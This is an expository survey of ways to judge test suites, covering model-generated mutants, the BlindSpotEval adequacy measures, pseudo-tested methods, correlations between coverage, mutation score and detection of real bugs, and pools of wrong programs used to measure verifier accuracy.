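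1. A model receives a class (a unit of code), its existing tests and an example of an earlier privacy bug, and writes a version of the class with similar bugs.
2. ACH keeps the mutant only if it compiles and passes all the existing tests.
3. A filter discards mutants that look equivalent.
4. A model writes a test that should pass on the original class and fail on the mutant, and ACH runs it to check.

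ACH processed 10,795 classes and obtained 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, but a quarter of these were textually identical to the original. After filtering, 4,660 mutants remained, and ACH wrote 571 tests that killed mutants the existing tests had missed.

The filter combines simple processing steps with a model's judgement. Foster and colleagues checked it against 381 hand-classified mutants. When the model alone called a mutant equivalent, it was right 79% of the time, and it found 47% of the equivalent mutants. Many of those it missed differed from the original only by a comment, which often described a bug that was not in the code. Once ACH removed added comments and discarded mutants identical to the original, the two figures rose to 95% and 96%. The researchers do not conclude that the model is highly skilled at judging equivalence, since most of these mutants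 were either obviously different from the original or obviously the same.

Messenger and WhatsApp engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73%. The Messenger engineers accepted 90 of 100 and the WhatsApp engineers 50 of 91, which may reflect different habits in the two teams. The engineers judged only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, but often accepted the others because they covered new code or checked an awkward special case. Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so keeping only tests that added it would have discarded almost half.

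Equivalent mutants do much less harm in ACH than in a mutation score. If ACH fails to detect one, it wastes some computation trying to kill the mutant and produces no test. Engineers see a mutant only alongside a test that has killed it, which proves that the mutant is not equivalent.

### Mutants designed to pass the existing tests

ACH shows the model the existing tests, but its prompt does not ask for a mutant that passes them. Kiele and colleagues gave a model the problem description, a correct solution and the original tests from HumanEval, and explicitly asked for a subtle bug that those tests would miss. They call the result a test-aware mutant. Given `is_leap` and suite S, a model could answer with B1.

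A mutant counted as a success if it passed the original tests and failed at least one test in the extended suite. With the tests in its prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, succeeded on 144 of the 164 problems, or 87.8%. With a matching prompt that left out the tests, it succeeded on only 20, or 12.2%, mostly because the original tests caught its bugs. Of all mutmut's mutants, 4.4% succeeded. The benefit of including the tests depends on the model, and GPT-4.1 mini reached only 31.7% even with them.

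Trial and error can replace much of this information. When Gemini was told what had gone wrong and allowed two more attempts, its success rate without the tests in the prompt rose to 83.5%. With the tests, Gemini reached 98.2% and needed about half as many attempts.

Some mutants also passed the extended suite. One of the researchers examined all 65 such mutants that Gemini had produced in its single attempts on HumanEval and a second benchmark, MBPP. Of these, 9 were equivalent, 7 relied on an ambiguity in the task description, and 49 were real faults that the extended suite had missed. For example, the tests for a problem about counting how often one string occurs inside another did not include an empty string.

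Mutants of this kind help find gaps but are unsuitable for scoring the suite that the model saw. That suite kills none of them by construction, so its mutation score is zero however good it is. We also can't use them to compare it fairly with another suite, which would get credit for every mutant it happened to kill. A fair comparison needs mutants that do not depend on either suite.

Chang and colleagues use mutants only to improve the tests. One model writes mutants where the current suite is weak, and another writes tests to kill the ones that survive. The two alternate, and the test writer always goes last. When the researchers replaced the mutant-writing model with a rule-based tool and changed nothing else, the tests detected 23 of 50 real bugs instead of 27. This difference is weak evidence that model-written mutants are better. The rule-based mutants still did better than coverage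 feedback, which led to 17 detected bugs.

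## Inputs and assertions that aggregate scores do not show

Coverage and mutation score are totals, so they do not show what kind of test is missing. A suite can score well without trying null, Java's value for "no object". In *Do Null-Type Mutation Operators Help Prevent Null-Type Faults?* (2020), a suite for a small example program killed all the mutants from three general-purpose tools. Three further mutants, in which null replaced another value, survived even though they were not equivalent to the original program.

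An alternative is to list the specific things a suite should try or check, called obligations, and score each kind separately. Shi and colleagues do this in BlindSpotEval, which derives the obligations from the source code of a Java function. Its three measures follow the usual steps of a unit test: choosing the inputs, running the function and checking the result.

### The three measures

Boundary-value adequacy (BVA) measures which special inputs the tests try for each parameter. Most of these inputs follow from the parameter's type: null for objects, null and empty for strings and lists, zero and negative for numbers, and both values for booleans. A direct comparison in the code, such as `x < 5`, adds values below, at and above 5.

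BVA of a parameter = special inputs tried / special inputs that apply

A function's BVA is the mean over its parameters. The assertions do not affect it.

Control-flow adequacy (CFA) measures whether a test fails when a branch changes. BlindSpotEval makes each `if` condition always true, then always false, and gives half a point for each change that makes an assertion fail. It also empties each `switch` case, each default group (the code that runs when no listed case matches) and each `catch` block (the code that handles an error), and removes statements that raise exceptions. Each of these changes earns one point if a test detects it and none otherwise. Code that the tests never reach earns no points.

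CFA = points earned / obligations for which the tool could make a working mutant

Oracle strength (OS) measures whether the assertions catch a changed result. BlindSpotEval might negate a returned boolean, add 1 to a returned integer, empty a returned list, or replace one type of exception with another.

OS = changed results caught / changed results that the tests reached

Accidental crashes do not count towards CFA or OS. Suppose a mutant returns null instead of an order, and the test then crashes when it calls `order.total()`, before it reaches its assertion. An ordinary mutation tool counts the mutant as killed, but Shi and colleagues call this an incidental kill and score it as zero, because the crash is not evidence that the assertion is good. *To Kill a Mutant* (2023) found that crashes contribute substantially to the test failures that kill mutants. BlindSpotEval counts a mutant as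 caught by a crash only when it has changed the type of an exception and the new exception escapes from the test, because the test had handled the original type.

### One function and one test

This function reads a number of seats from a text, assumes one seat if the text is not a number, and adds a guest seat for VIPs:

```
static int seats(String text, boolean vip) {
    int seats = 0;
    try {
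        seats = Integer.parseInt(text);
    } catch (NumberFormatException e) {
        seats = 1;
    }
    if (vip) {
        seats = seats + 1;
    }
    return seats;
}
```

Suppose a model writes a test with two assertions:

```
assertEquals(5, seats("4", true));
assertTrue(seats("2", false) > 0);
```

| Measure | Obligation | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVA | `text` is null or empty | the test tries neither | 0 of 2 |
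| BVA | `vip` is true or false | the test tries both | 2 of 2 |
| CFA | `if (vip)` | the test fails if the condition is always false, but passes if it is always true | 0.5 of 1 |
| CFA | `catch` block | the test never reaches it | 0 of 1 |
| OS | returned value | the test fails if the function returns `seats + 1` | 1 of 1 |

The test's BVA is 0.5, its CFA is 0.25 and its OS is 1. If the condition is always true, the second call returns 3 instead of 2, but the second assertion still passes because it only requires a result above 0. Neither branch coverage nor OS shows this weakness. Branch coverage is 100% because `vip` is true in one call and false in the other. OS is 1 because it needs only one assertion to fail, and the first assertion checks an exact value. A high OS therefore means little when CFA is low.

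### What the generated tests left out

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to tests for 895 functions from The Stack v2, a large collection of public source code. The functions were in the top 5% by at least one of two measures of complexity, with a median length of about 35 lines. Four models (GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B) wrote tests with four prompting methods:

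- a plain request;
- a request to plan the tests first;
- planning plus one round of feedback about surviving mutants;
- Panta, an existing tool that guides the model with an analysis of the program's branches.

This produced 14,320 tests, of which 10,329 (72.1%) were usable. Of the rest, 1,437 did not compile, 1,384 failed when run, 1,073 were placeholders from Panta that asserted only that true is true, and 97 were unclassified. The failures included 623 wrong-oracle tests (4.4% of all tests), which expected a different result from the one the function gave. Because 65% of Qwen's tests were unusable, Qwen contributed just 12% of the scored tests, and the averages below mostly describe the other three models.

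| Measure | Obligation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BVA | boolean inputs | above 93% |
| BVA | empty inputs | 38.8% |
| BVA | null inputs | 34.8% |
| BVA | negative inputs | 23.8% |
| CFA | `if` conditions | 0.448 |
| CFA | default groups | 0.312 |
| CFA | `catch` blocks | 0.100 |
| OS | returned values | 0.842 |
| OS | exceptions | 0.625 |

The models mostly tested ordinary inputs and expected behaviour. This seems to be partly a habit that prompting can change. GPT-5.4 tested null in 33% of applicable cases with a plain request, 66% when it planned first, and 69% after feedback about mutants. The true rates are probably somewhat higher than those in the table, because BlindSpotEval counts only values it can identify, and it could not determine the values of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests.

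A low score for `catch` blocks is less surprising, since a test has to cause an error to reach one. Some of the missing points may not matter much. If a `catch` block only writes a message to a log, a check on the returned value can't detect that the block has been emptied.

The mutation tool PIT gives a much higher kill rate for `if` conditions, at 0.927. Shi and colleagues attribute much of this difference to scoring, because the PIT figure gives full credit for a condition if the tests kill any of its mutants. PIT also made mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that raise exceptions, compared with 98.2% for BlindSpotEval. However, for each kind of branch, PIT's reported kill rate is within one percentage point of the share of branches for which it made any mutants. This is an odd coincidence, so the comparison of kill rates needs some caution.

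The tests score well on average for returned values, but they often miss changes to the contents of objects. For 1,620 of the 2,670 object results that could be scored, BlindSpotEval replaced the object with null, and the tests caught 83% of these changes. An assertion that the result is not null would be enough to catch them. When BlindSpotEval built the object with default contents, the tests caught only 53 of 163 changes. Assertions about exceptions often accept any exception, so the test passes whichever type the function raises.

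Better assertions can fix many such gaps without new inputs. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) found that between 19% and 84% of surviving mutants, depending on the project, had already changed a value that an existing test could check.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and Gemma write tests for 700 simple functions, with a median length of three lines. Negative and empty inputs were again among the least tested, so complexity does not fully explain those gaps. The comparison provides little evidence about the other weaknesses, because the simple functions had no `catch` blocks and only 74 parameters that could be null, and only 13 of the functions had exceptions to score.

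### Deleting a whole method

Control-flow adequacy adapts an older and cruder technique called extreme mutation, which deletes the whole body of a method. If the method must return a value, the tool makes it return a fixed one, such as 0 or 1 for an integer. A method is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none fails after any of these changes.

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, describe a calculator that starts at 0. A test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. The test covers every statement and branch, but it still passes if the `add` method does nothing, because 0 is even. In the 14 Java projects they studied, an average of 11% of the methods that unit tests ran were pseudo-tested in this way. The average was 35% for system tests, which run large parts of a program at once and check the end result.

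In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) found pseudo-tested methods in all 21 projects they studied, at rates from 1% to 46%. One test, for a class that copies data to two destinations, asserted that both had the same contents. It passed even when the class wrote nothing, because both destinations were then empty. Another test had no assertion, and when the researchers added one, they found that one of the test's inputs was wrong.

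Their study also shows how much incidental kills can distort a mutation score. PIT made 69 mutants of one method in jsoup, a library for reading web pages. The tests killed all of them, for a score of 100%, because every mutant crashed the program. When the researchers deleted the body of the method, no test failed.

Not every pseudo-tested method needs a better test. Developers from three projects looked at 101 of them and considered only 30 worth the effort.

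A weak test suite can easily pass extreme mutation on a short program. Extreme mutation would make `is_leap` always return True or always return False, and suite S, which tests only 2024 and 2023, catches both changes. S still accepts the wrong programs B1 and B2. Smaller deletions are a stricter test. In *Where Tests Fall Short*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026) removed or altered one statement at a time and recorded which changes made no test fail. In their example, a function builds an XML tag, and the test checks only that the result contains the closing tag, so it still passes when the statement that inserts the content is deleted. Checked coverage counts that statement as checked because it influenced the result. On 30 Java classes, the statements flagged by deletion had a median mutation score of 0.32, compared with 0.76 for those flagged by checked coverage. Deletion was therefore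 better at finding weakly tested code, and it was also faster.

### Obligations that the code does not contain

BlindSpotEval can miss important inputs even when the code is correct. A Java version of the one-line `is_leap` has two special inputs (zero and a negative number), one returned value, and no branches of the kinds that CFA scores. If we add the years 0 and −1 to S, with the outputs that `is_leap` gives, the suite scores full marks on BVA and OS. B1 still passes, because no obligation requires a test for a year like 1900. In the longer version of `is_leap`, the rule about centuries has its own `if`, so CFA reveals the gap. The score therefore depends on how the programmer structured the code, as it does with coverage.

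A rule that is entirely missing from the code creates no obligation, just as it does not lower coverage. BlindSpotEval would also discard a test that exposed the omission, as mutation testing does. On B1, it would classify the correct test "1900 should give False" as having a wrong oracle. Some of the 623 tests classified this way may also have been correct and exposed a bug in the function.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests pass on faulty code but fail on the correct version. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed only on the faulty code, while 2.4% to 4.8% passed only on the correct code.

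One way to rely less on the code is to take obligations from the documentation as well. In *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, Paul and Holmes (2026) had a language model read the documentation and code of methods in ten Java libraries, list the behaviours a user would expect, and then check which of these the tests verified. For example, according to its documentation, one method returns an empty array, and the same array every time. Its only test covers all the method's code but checks only that the array is empty.

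Paul and Holmes estimate that at least 17.5% of the listed behaviours were untested, after correcting for the model's errors on a hand-checked sample. The model also flagged a gap in 29.6% of the methods with a perfect mutation score. That figure is probably too high, since only about 71% of all flagged gaps were genuine. For tests generated by ASTER, a tool based on language models, the estimated share of untested behaviours was 27.1% on four of the libraries.

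Documentation also helps prevent the opposite mistake of demanding too much. In Java, `seats(null, false)` returns 1, because `parseInt` throws the same exception for null as for a word. A test that expects 1 would increase BVA. But if the task description does not mention null, the test is over-specified and would fail a correct program that rejects null. Omitting the null test can therefore be the right choice for a suite that grades other people's programs.

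Shi and colleagues did not test whether their scores predict how well a suite detects real bugs better than coverage or mutation score does. For now, BlindSpotEval is better suited to finding specific gaps in a suite than to deciding which of two suites is the better grader.

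## Whether coverage and mutation score predict the detection of real bugs

Coverage and mutation score are useful substitutes for bug detection only if suites with higher scores also detect more real bugs. Researchers can check this on programs with known bugs, and many use Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. For each bug, it contains the faulty version of the program, the developers' fixed version and at least one test that exposes the bug. A suite detects the bug if one of its tests passes on the fixed version and fails on the faulty one.

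The usual statistic is Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 if two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Zhao and colleagues call a correlation weak below 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.7, and strong above 0.7.

### The dispute over human-written tests

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real bugs from five Java programs. The researchers compared the developers' tests from before and after each bug fix, and generated other suites with older automatic tools. Suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more real bugs, even after the researchers took coverage into account. Mutation score also predicted detection better than statement coverage did.

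Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 suites for five large Java systems by drawing at random from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). When they ignored size, suites with more coverage had clearly higher mutation scores. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more strongly correlated with mutation score. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested code but should not be a target. However, they measured effectiveness by mutation score, so their results are only indirect evidence about real bugs.

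Their concern was that suite size is a confounder, a third quantity that raises the other two and so makes them look related. Here are eight invented suites for a program with ten known bugs:

| Suites | Tests in each | Coverage | Bugs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 10 | 30%, 30%, 50%, 50% | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
| E, F, G, H | 100 | 70%, 70%, 90%, 90% | 7, 9, 7, 9 |

Across all eight suites, the correlation between coverage and detected bugs is 0.85. Among the four small suites it is 0, because the suites with 50% coverage detect the same number of bugs on average as those with 30%. It is also 0 among the four large ones. If we already know a suite's size, knowing its coverage doesn't help us predict how many bugs it detects.

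Papadakis and colleagues applied the same control for suite size to mutation score and real bugs in 2018. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment. For each of 231 Defects4J bugs, Papadakis and colleagues pooled the developers' tests with tool-generated tests and drew thousands of random suites from the pool. Mutation score correlated moderately to strongly with bug detection when they ignored suite size, but negligibly to weakly when they held it fixed.

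### Whether fixing the size is the right control

In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, Gopinath and colleagues (2014) argued that developers usually have to judge the one suite they have rather than compare several for the same program. They therefore studied about 250 Java projects, each with its own suite. Statement coverage predicted mutation score well, and adding suite size to the model did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that size may have added nothing only because it was so closely related to coverage, which was already in the model.

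Chen and colleagues, including Gopinath, Holmes and Just, who had published conflicting results, tried to settle the matter in a 2020 paper. They argue that test suite size is not a confounder and that experimenters should not fix it artificially. Developers often write one test per function or use case, so more thorough suites are naturally larger. Earlier work had also found that large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage were unattainable in practice.

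The leap-year program supports their argument. Suite S, which tests only 2024 and 2023, rejects the wrong programs B1 and B2 once we add tests for 1900 and 2000. The larger size does not explain the improvement, since adding 2021 and 2022 instead would have made the suite just as large but no stricter. Fixing the size also tends to weaken the correlation between coverage and bug detection, because random suites of equal size tend to have similar coverage, and a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities barely varies.

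A fair comparison of coverage and mutation score must account for the size of the test suites. Chen and colleagues built some suites to reach the highest possible coverage and others to kill as many mutants as possible. The suites built to kill mutants detected more real bugs on average, but they were also substantially larger, so this result alone does not show that killing mutants is a better goal than coverage.

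Whether to control for suite size therefore depends on the decision. A team limited to 100 tests should compare suites of 100 tests. Someone who wants to know whether a suite is strict enough to grade programs has less reason to care whether its high score comes from more tests or better ones.

### The replication with language models

Zhao and colleagues repeated these analyses on tests written by language models. They chose 318 buggy methods from the 17 projects in Defects4J and used 11 models from six developers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite for the buggy version of each method and one for the fixed version. The resulting 8,268 suites contain 101,123 tests, or about 12 per suite.

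In the main analysis, the models saw the fixed version. This resembles regression testing, in which a programmer writes tests for working code to catch bugs that somebody introduces later. The researchers examined the correlations in three ways:

- **Between models:** each of the 13 settings is one point, with its average coverage or mutation score and the share of bugs that its suites detected.
- **Within a model:** each point is a random draw of 100 methods with the suites that one model wrote for them. The researchers made 1,000 draws and repeated the analysis for every setting.
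- **Pooled:** the draws come from all the models, so the correlation mixes differences between models with differences within them.

The table shows the correlations with bug detection when coverage and mutation score are averages over methods.

| Measure | Pooled | Between models | Between models, 10 tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | 0.617 | 0.589 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | 0.861 | 0.858 |
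| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.475 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.511 | 0.493 | 0.532 |

Models whose test suites had higher branch coverage or raw mutation scores also detected more bugs. Among suites written by the same model, every correlation with bug detection was weak, and those for coverage were typically below 0.2.

Holding suite size constant made little difference here. The number of tests had almost no correlation with mutation score in the pooled analysis, and its correlation with bug detection between models was about 0.4 and not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues attribute the contrast with older studies to how the suites were built. A model writes a suite for one method, and probably writes more tests when the method needs them. The older studies drew tests from a pool for a whole project, so each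 extra test was likely to reach code the others had missed.

The between-model correlations are computed from only 13 points. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the branch-coverage correlation runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. For statement coverage it runs from about 0.10 to 0.87, so the apparent advantage of branch coverage could be chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes independent points, but two models appear twice and several share a developer. The results with fixed suite sizes come from the same models, so they don't independently confirm the correlations.

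The two highest correlations fell to 0.542 for branch coverage and 0.622 for raw mutation score when the researchers added up all branches and all mutants instead of averaging over methods.

### Tests written from buggy code

The code given to a model often already contains a bug that the tests are supposed to reveal. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the faulty versions, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in all three views. They did not compute mutation scores, which are meaningless when the original program is buggy.

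One of their examples is `StringUtils.equals`, a Java method that should return true if two pieces of text have the same contents. Java has several types for text, including `String` and `StringBuilder`. The faulty version uses a built-in method of `String` that returns true only if the other text is also a `String`. The faulty version therefore returns false for the `String` "abc" and a `StringBuilder` containing "abc".

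A model given the fixed version wrote a test with these two texts and asserted that the result is true. When given the faulty version, the same model used the same inputs but asserted that the result is false. Both tests run the method on the input that triggers the bug, so coverage cannot distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which models shown buggy code still wrote some tests that exposed the bug, but substantially fewer than when they saw correct code. Of the evaluations of model-written tests that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only this one considered buggy input. The others may therefore overstate how well their models would write tests for code that nobody has checked.

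### Newer models on Python classes

An experiment with newer models found almost no relationship between coverage and mutation score. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) used ten model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and four prompts to generate 4,000 suites for 100 Python classes. Among the suites that ran successfully, mutation score correlated at 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage.

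The correlation is low mainly because median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt, so coverage varied too little to predict much. The low correlation therefore does not mean that running more code is useless. The study also included no real bugs, so we don't know which suites would have detected more of them.

Longer suites had slightly lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.39 between the number of lines in a suite and its score. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that writing more tests does not by itself make a model's suite stricter.

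The experiment also shows how much a ranking of models can depend on how we score suites that do not run. DeepSeek Chat had the highest average mutation score, 94.6%, but its suites completed mutation testing on only 18% of attempts. GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning scored 90.7% and completed mutation testing on 78%. If we count every failed suite as zero, their averages become about 17% and 71%. Some failures had little to do with testing ability. Most of Claude's, for example, occurred because the prompt capitalized the class name incorrectly and the model copied it.

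### How closely mutants resemble real bugs

A mutation score can predict bug detection only if the tests that kill mutants also tend to catch real bugs. To check this, researchers mutate the fixed version of a program and compare the tests that fail on each mutant with those that fail on the buggy version. A mutant is coupled to the bug if at least one test fails on both.

The Ochiai coefficient measures how closely the two sets of failing tests match:

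Ochiai similarity = tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug)

It is 1 if exactly the same tests fail on both and 0 if no test fails on both. Suppose B1, which leaves out the rule about centuries, is a real bug. If the suite tests 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 with the right expected outputs, only the test for 1900 fails on B1.

| Mutant of `is_leap` | Failing tests | Ochiai similarity to B1 |
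|---|---|---|
| `100` → `101` | 1900 | 1 / √(1 × 1) = 1 |
| `!=` → `==` | 2024, 1900 | 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71 |
| `or` → `and` | 2024, 2000 | 0 |

Two programs with a similarity of 1 can still behave differently, because the coefficient depends on which tests the suite contains. The first mutant gives the wrong result for 2020, a multiple of 101, while B1 gives the right one.

Fixed mutation operators cannot imitate some bugs. Tip and colleagues describe one in a JavaScript library for time zones. To format an offset given in minutes, the program divided it by 60 and rounded down without first removing the minus sign. An offset of −210 minutes, which should be −3:30, became −4:30. The developer fixed this with a call to `Math.abs`, but the mutation tool StrykerJS has no operator that removes such a call. For each of the four real bugs in a case study, LLMorpheus, their tool based on a language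 model, produced either the original bug or a mutant that made the same tests fail.

*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made a much larger comparison, using 851 Java bugs. It covered two tools that apply fixed rules, PIT and Major, and two methods that use a language model. The model-based methods were a Java version of LLMorpheus and the study's own prompt, LLMut, which shows the model six examples of real bugs. The table gives the results for these two methods with DeepSeek-V3.

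| Source of mutants | Bugs with at least one coupled mutant | Share of mutants that are coupled | Average Ochiai similarity | Mutants that compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.5% | 0.230 | 100% |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 0.355 | 97% |
| LLMorpheus | 69.3% | 52.0% | 0.260 | 68.1% |
| LLMut | 91.1% | 50.8% | 0.598 | 77.6% |

This advantage also appeared on 246 bugs from programming contests held after the cutoff for GPT-4o's training data. With GPT-4o, LLMut produced a coupled mutant for 208 of them, compared with 138 for Major. Memory of the original bugs could still explain part of the advantage on Defects4J, because most of those bugs are older than the models.

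The advantage is much smaller for mutants that closely imitate a real bug. The share of mutants that made all the bug-revealing tests fail, and no others, was 10.1% for PIT, 9.6% for Major, 11.8% for LLMorpheus and 11.2% for LLMut. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* reports a similar figure for 32,002 rule-based mutants and 144 real bugs, using a scale based partly on why the tests failed. Just under 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a bug, although about half of the bugs had at least one such mutant.

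These comparisons also depend heavily on how many mutants a model produces. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) again used the LLMut prompt with GPT-4o, on 701 Defects4J bugs. The bug detection rate was 29.9%, compared with 89.9% in the earlier study, which used a different mix of bugs and a slightly different definition of the rate. GPT-4o returned only 14% of the mutants requested.

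They then split each method into smaller pieces and showed the model similar bugs from other projects. GPT-4o now returned 17,579 mutants instead of 6,519, and the detection rate rose to 89.4%. The share of coupled mutants barely changed, from 37.9% to 37.2%. The improvement therefore seems to have come mostly from having more mutants spread over more bugs.

Neither study examined whether a mutation score predicts bug detection better when the mutants are written by a model than when they are generated by fixed rules. Zhao and colleagues used PIT, which had the lowest share of coupled mutants of the methods Wang, Chen and colleagues compared. More realistic mutants might give stronger correlations, but a few mutants that closely resemble real bugs can make little difference to a score that gives equal weight to hundreds of easy ones.

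### Ranking models and scoring single suites

The correlations between models are useful for choosing a model to write tests. If the code is correct and one model's suites have a much higher average branch coverage or raw mutation score than another's, they probably detect more real bugs. Raising a model's coverage would not necessarily make its suites detect more bugs, however. A more capable model probably writes tests that run more of the code and have better assertions, so ability may be a confounder, as size is in the invented example.

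A training reward has to score individual suites, and the evidence that coverage and mutation score predict the detection of real bugs is much weaker at that level. In the experiment by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, the choice of model explained only about 2% of the variation in mutation score among the suites that ran. Nearly all the variation was therefore among suites by the same model, where Zhao and colleagues found only weak correlations with the detection of real bugs. Averaging over random draws leaves the expected correlation unchanged, so their use of draws of 100 methods does not hide a stronger relationship.

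To train a test writer, an algorithm such as GRPO compares several suites for the same program, but even the within-model analysis compares suites for different methods, because each model wrote only one suite per method. Some methods' bugs are harder to trigger than others. The analysis shows that we cannot use coverage to predict for which methods a model's tests will detect the bug.

The experiment by Papadakis and colleagues is closer to this situation because it compared many suites for the same bug, although people and older tools wrote the tests. Mutation score predicted the detection of real bugs much better when the suites differed in size than when they were the same size. If the same holds for suites written by language models, a reward based on mutation score would mostly favour suites with more tests, and would be a poor guide to which of two equally large suites detects more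 real bugs.

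## Fault detection on collections of wrong programs

Coverage and mutation score are weak evidence of which of two similar suites is the better grader. A more direct measure is the suite's true negative rate on a pool of programs known to be wrong. The result depends heavily on which wrong programs the pool contains.

### Two scores from one pool

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, define the detection rate for a single wrong program as the probability that the suite contains a test that the program fails. For a fixed suite this is simply 1 or 0. Averaged over a pool, it is the true negative rate under another name. A stricter score counts whole problems:

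verifier accuracy = problems for which the suite rejects every known wrong program / all problems

Suite S, which tests only 2024 and 2023, catches neither of the wrong leap-year programs B1 and B2. Its detection rate on this pool is 0%, although it runs every statement of `is_leap` and kills four of the six non-equivalent mutants. Adding a test for 1900 catches B1 and raises the detection rate to 50%, but verifier accuracy stays at 0% because B2 still passes. Adding a test for 2000 as well raises both scores to 100%.

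Detection rate can be high while verifier accuracy is low. If a suite catches each of 20 wrong programs independently with probability 0.95, it catches all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Ma and colleagues report such a gap for SAGA, their test generator, in which a language model studies people's correct and incorrect solutions before writing tests. On 270 recent contest problems with about 41 wrong submissions each, SAGA had a detection rate of 90.62% and a verifier accuracy of 32.58%. If the misses were independent, verifier accuracy would be only about 2%, so the misses must be concentrated in some of the problems.

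Verifier accuracy falls as the pool grows, even if the suite stays the same, so figures from pools of different sizes are not comparable. The metric is also sensitive to bad labels. If a pool of 41 "wrong" programs includes one that is correct, a perfect suite scores 0 on that problem.

Writing more tests does not necessarily catch every fault. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote tests to expose wrong specifications, which are mathematical statements of what a system should do. With five tests per requirement, the tests missed an average of only 6.43% of the wrong specifications, but they caught all of them for just five requirements. A brute-force search showed that two well-chosen tests would usually have been enough, but the search had access to the wrong specifications, which a test writer normally doesn't have.

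### Where the wrong programs come from

There are four common sources of wrong programs, and each gives too much weight to some errors.

| Source | Errors it over-represents | Errors it tends to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Contest submissions by people | common slips that many contestants make | errors that the contest's own tests miss |
| Failed model answers | habitual mistakes of the models that wrote them | mistakes of people and of other models |
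| Historical bugs | faults that somebody noticed and fixed in an established project | faults that nobody noticed, or that never got into the project |
| Plausible wrong patches made on purpose | small departures from a known solution | completely wrong approaches |

Contest submissions are the easiest wrong programs to collect in bulk. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) took 200 wrong submissions for each of 500 problems from the contest site Codeforces. They left out problems with fewer than 1,000 wrong submissions, which favours popular problems. Submissions are counted as wrong only if they fail the contest's tests, and those tests have gaps. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that test suites from contest sites, even with generated inputs added, were enough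 for basic checks but not for showing where different programs fail together.

Researchers can remove some of the repetition. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) kept only one human-written program per author, excluded programs that failed every test, and grouped programs that passed and failed exactly the same tests.

Models and people make different errors. When Ma and colleagues plotted both, the models' errors clustered tightly while the human errors were spread out. Test suites built mostly from model-generated data missed human-written bugs much more often than they missed model errors, though they still missed many model errors. Ma and colleagues also submitted model solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, to the puzzle site LeetCode, which rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems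 and 40% of those to hard ones.

Ma and colleagues conclude that test writers should learn from human errors. This seems right for a general-purpose suite, but a suite used in training grades only programs written by the model being trained. Suppose a suite tests 2023, 2024 and 1900, and the pool consists of nine copies of B1 and one of B2. The detection rate is 90%, but if the model usually forgets the rule about 400, as in B2, the suite will accept most of the model's wrong programs. The detection rate is a good estimate of how strict the suite will be in training only if the pool has a similar mix of errors to the model's own output.

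The natural pool is therefore the model's own failed answers, labelled by a stricter check than the suite under test. The pool needs regular updates because the model's errors change as it learns. Failed answers can also be scarce. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) assembled 2,324 wrong programs for 180 tasks, but only 166 came from models and the rest were mutants of the reference solutions. Each program also had to fail at least one of the task's public examples, so the pool leaves out wrong programs that pass them all.

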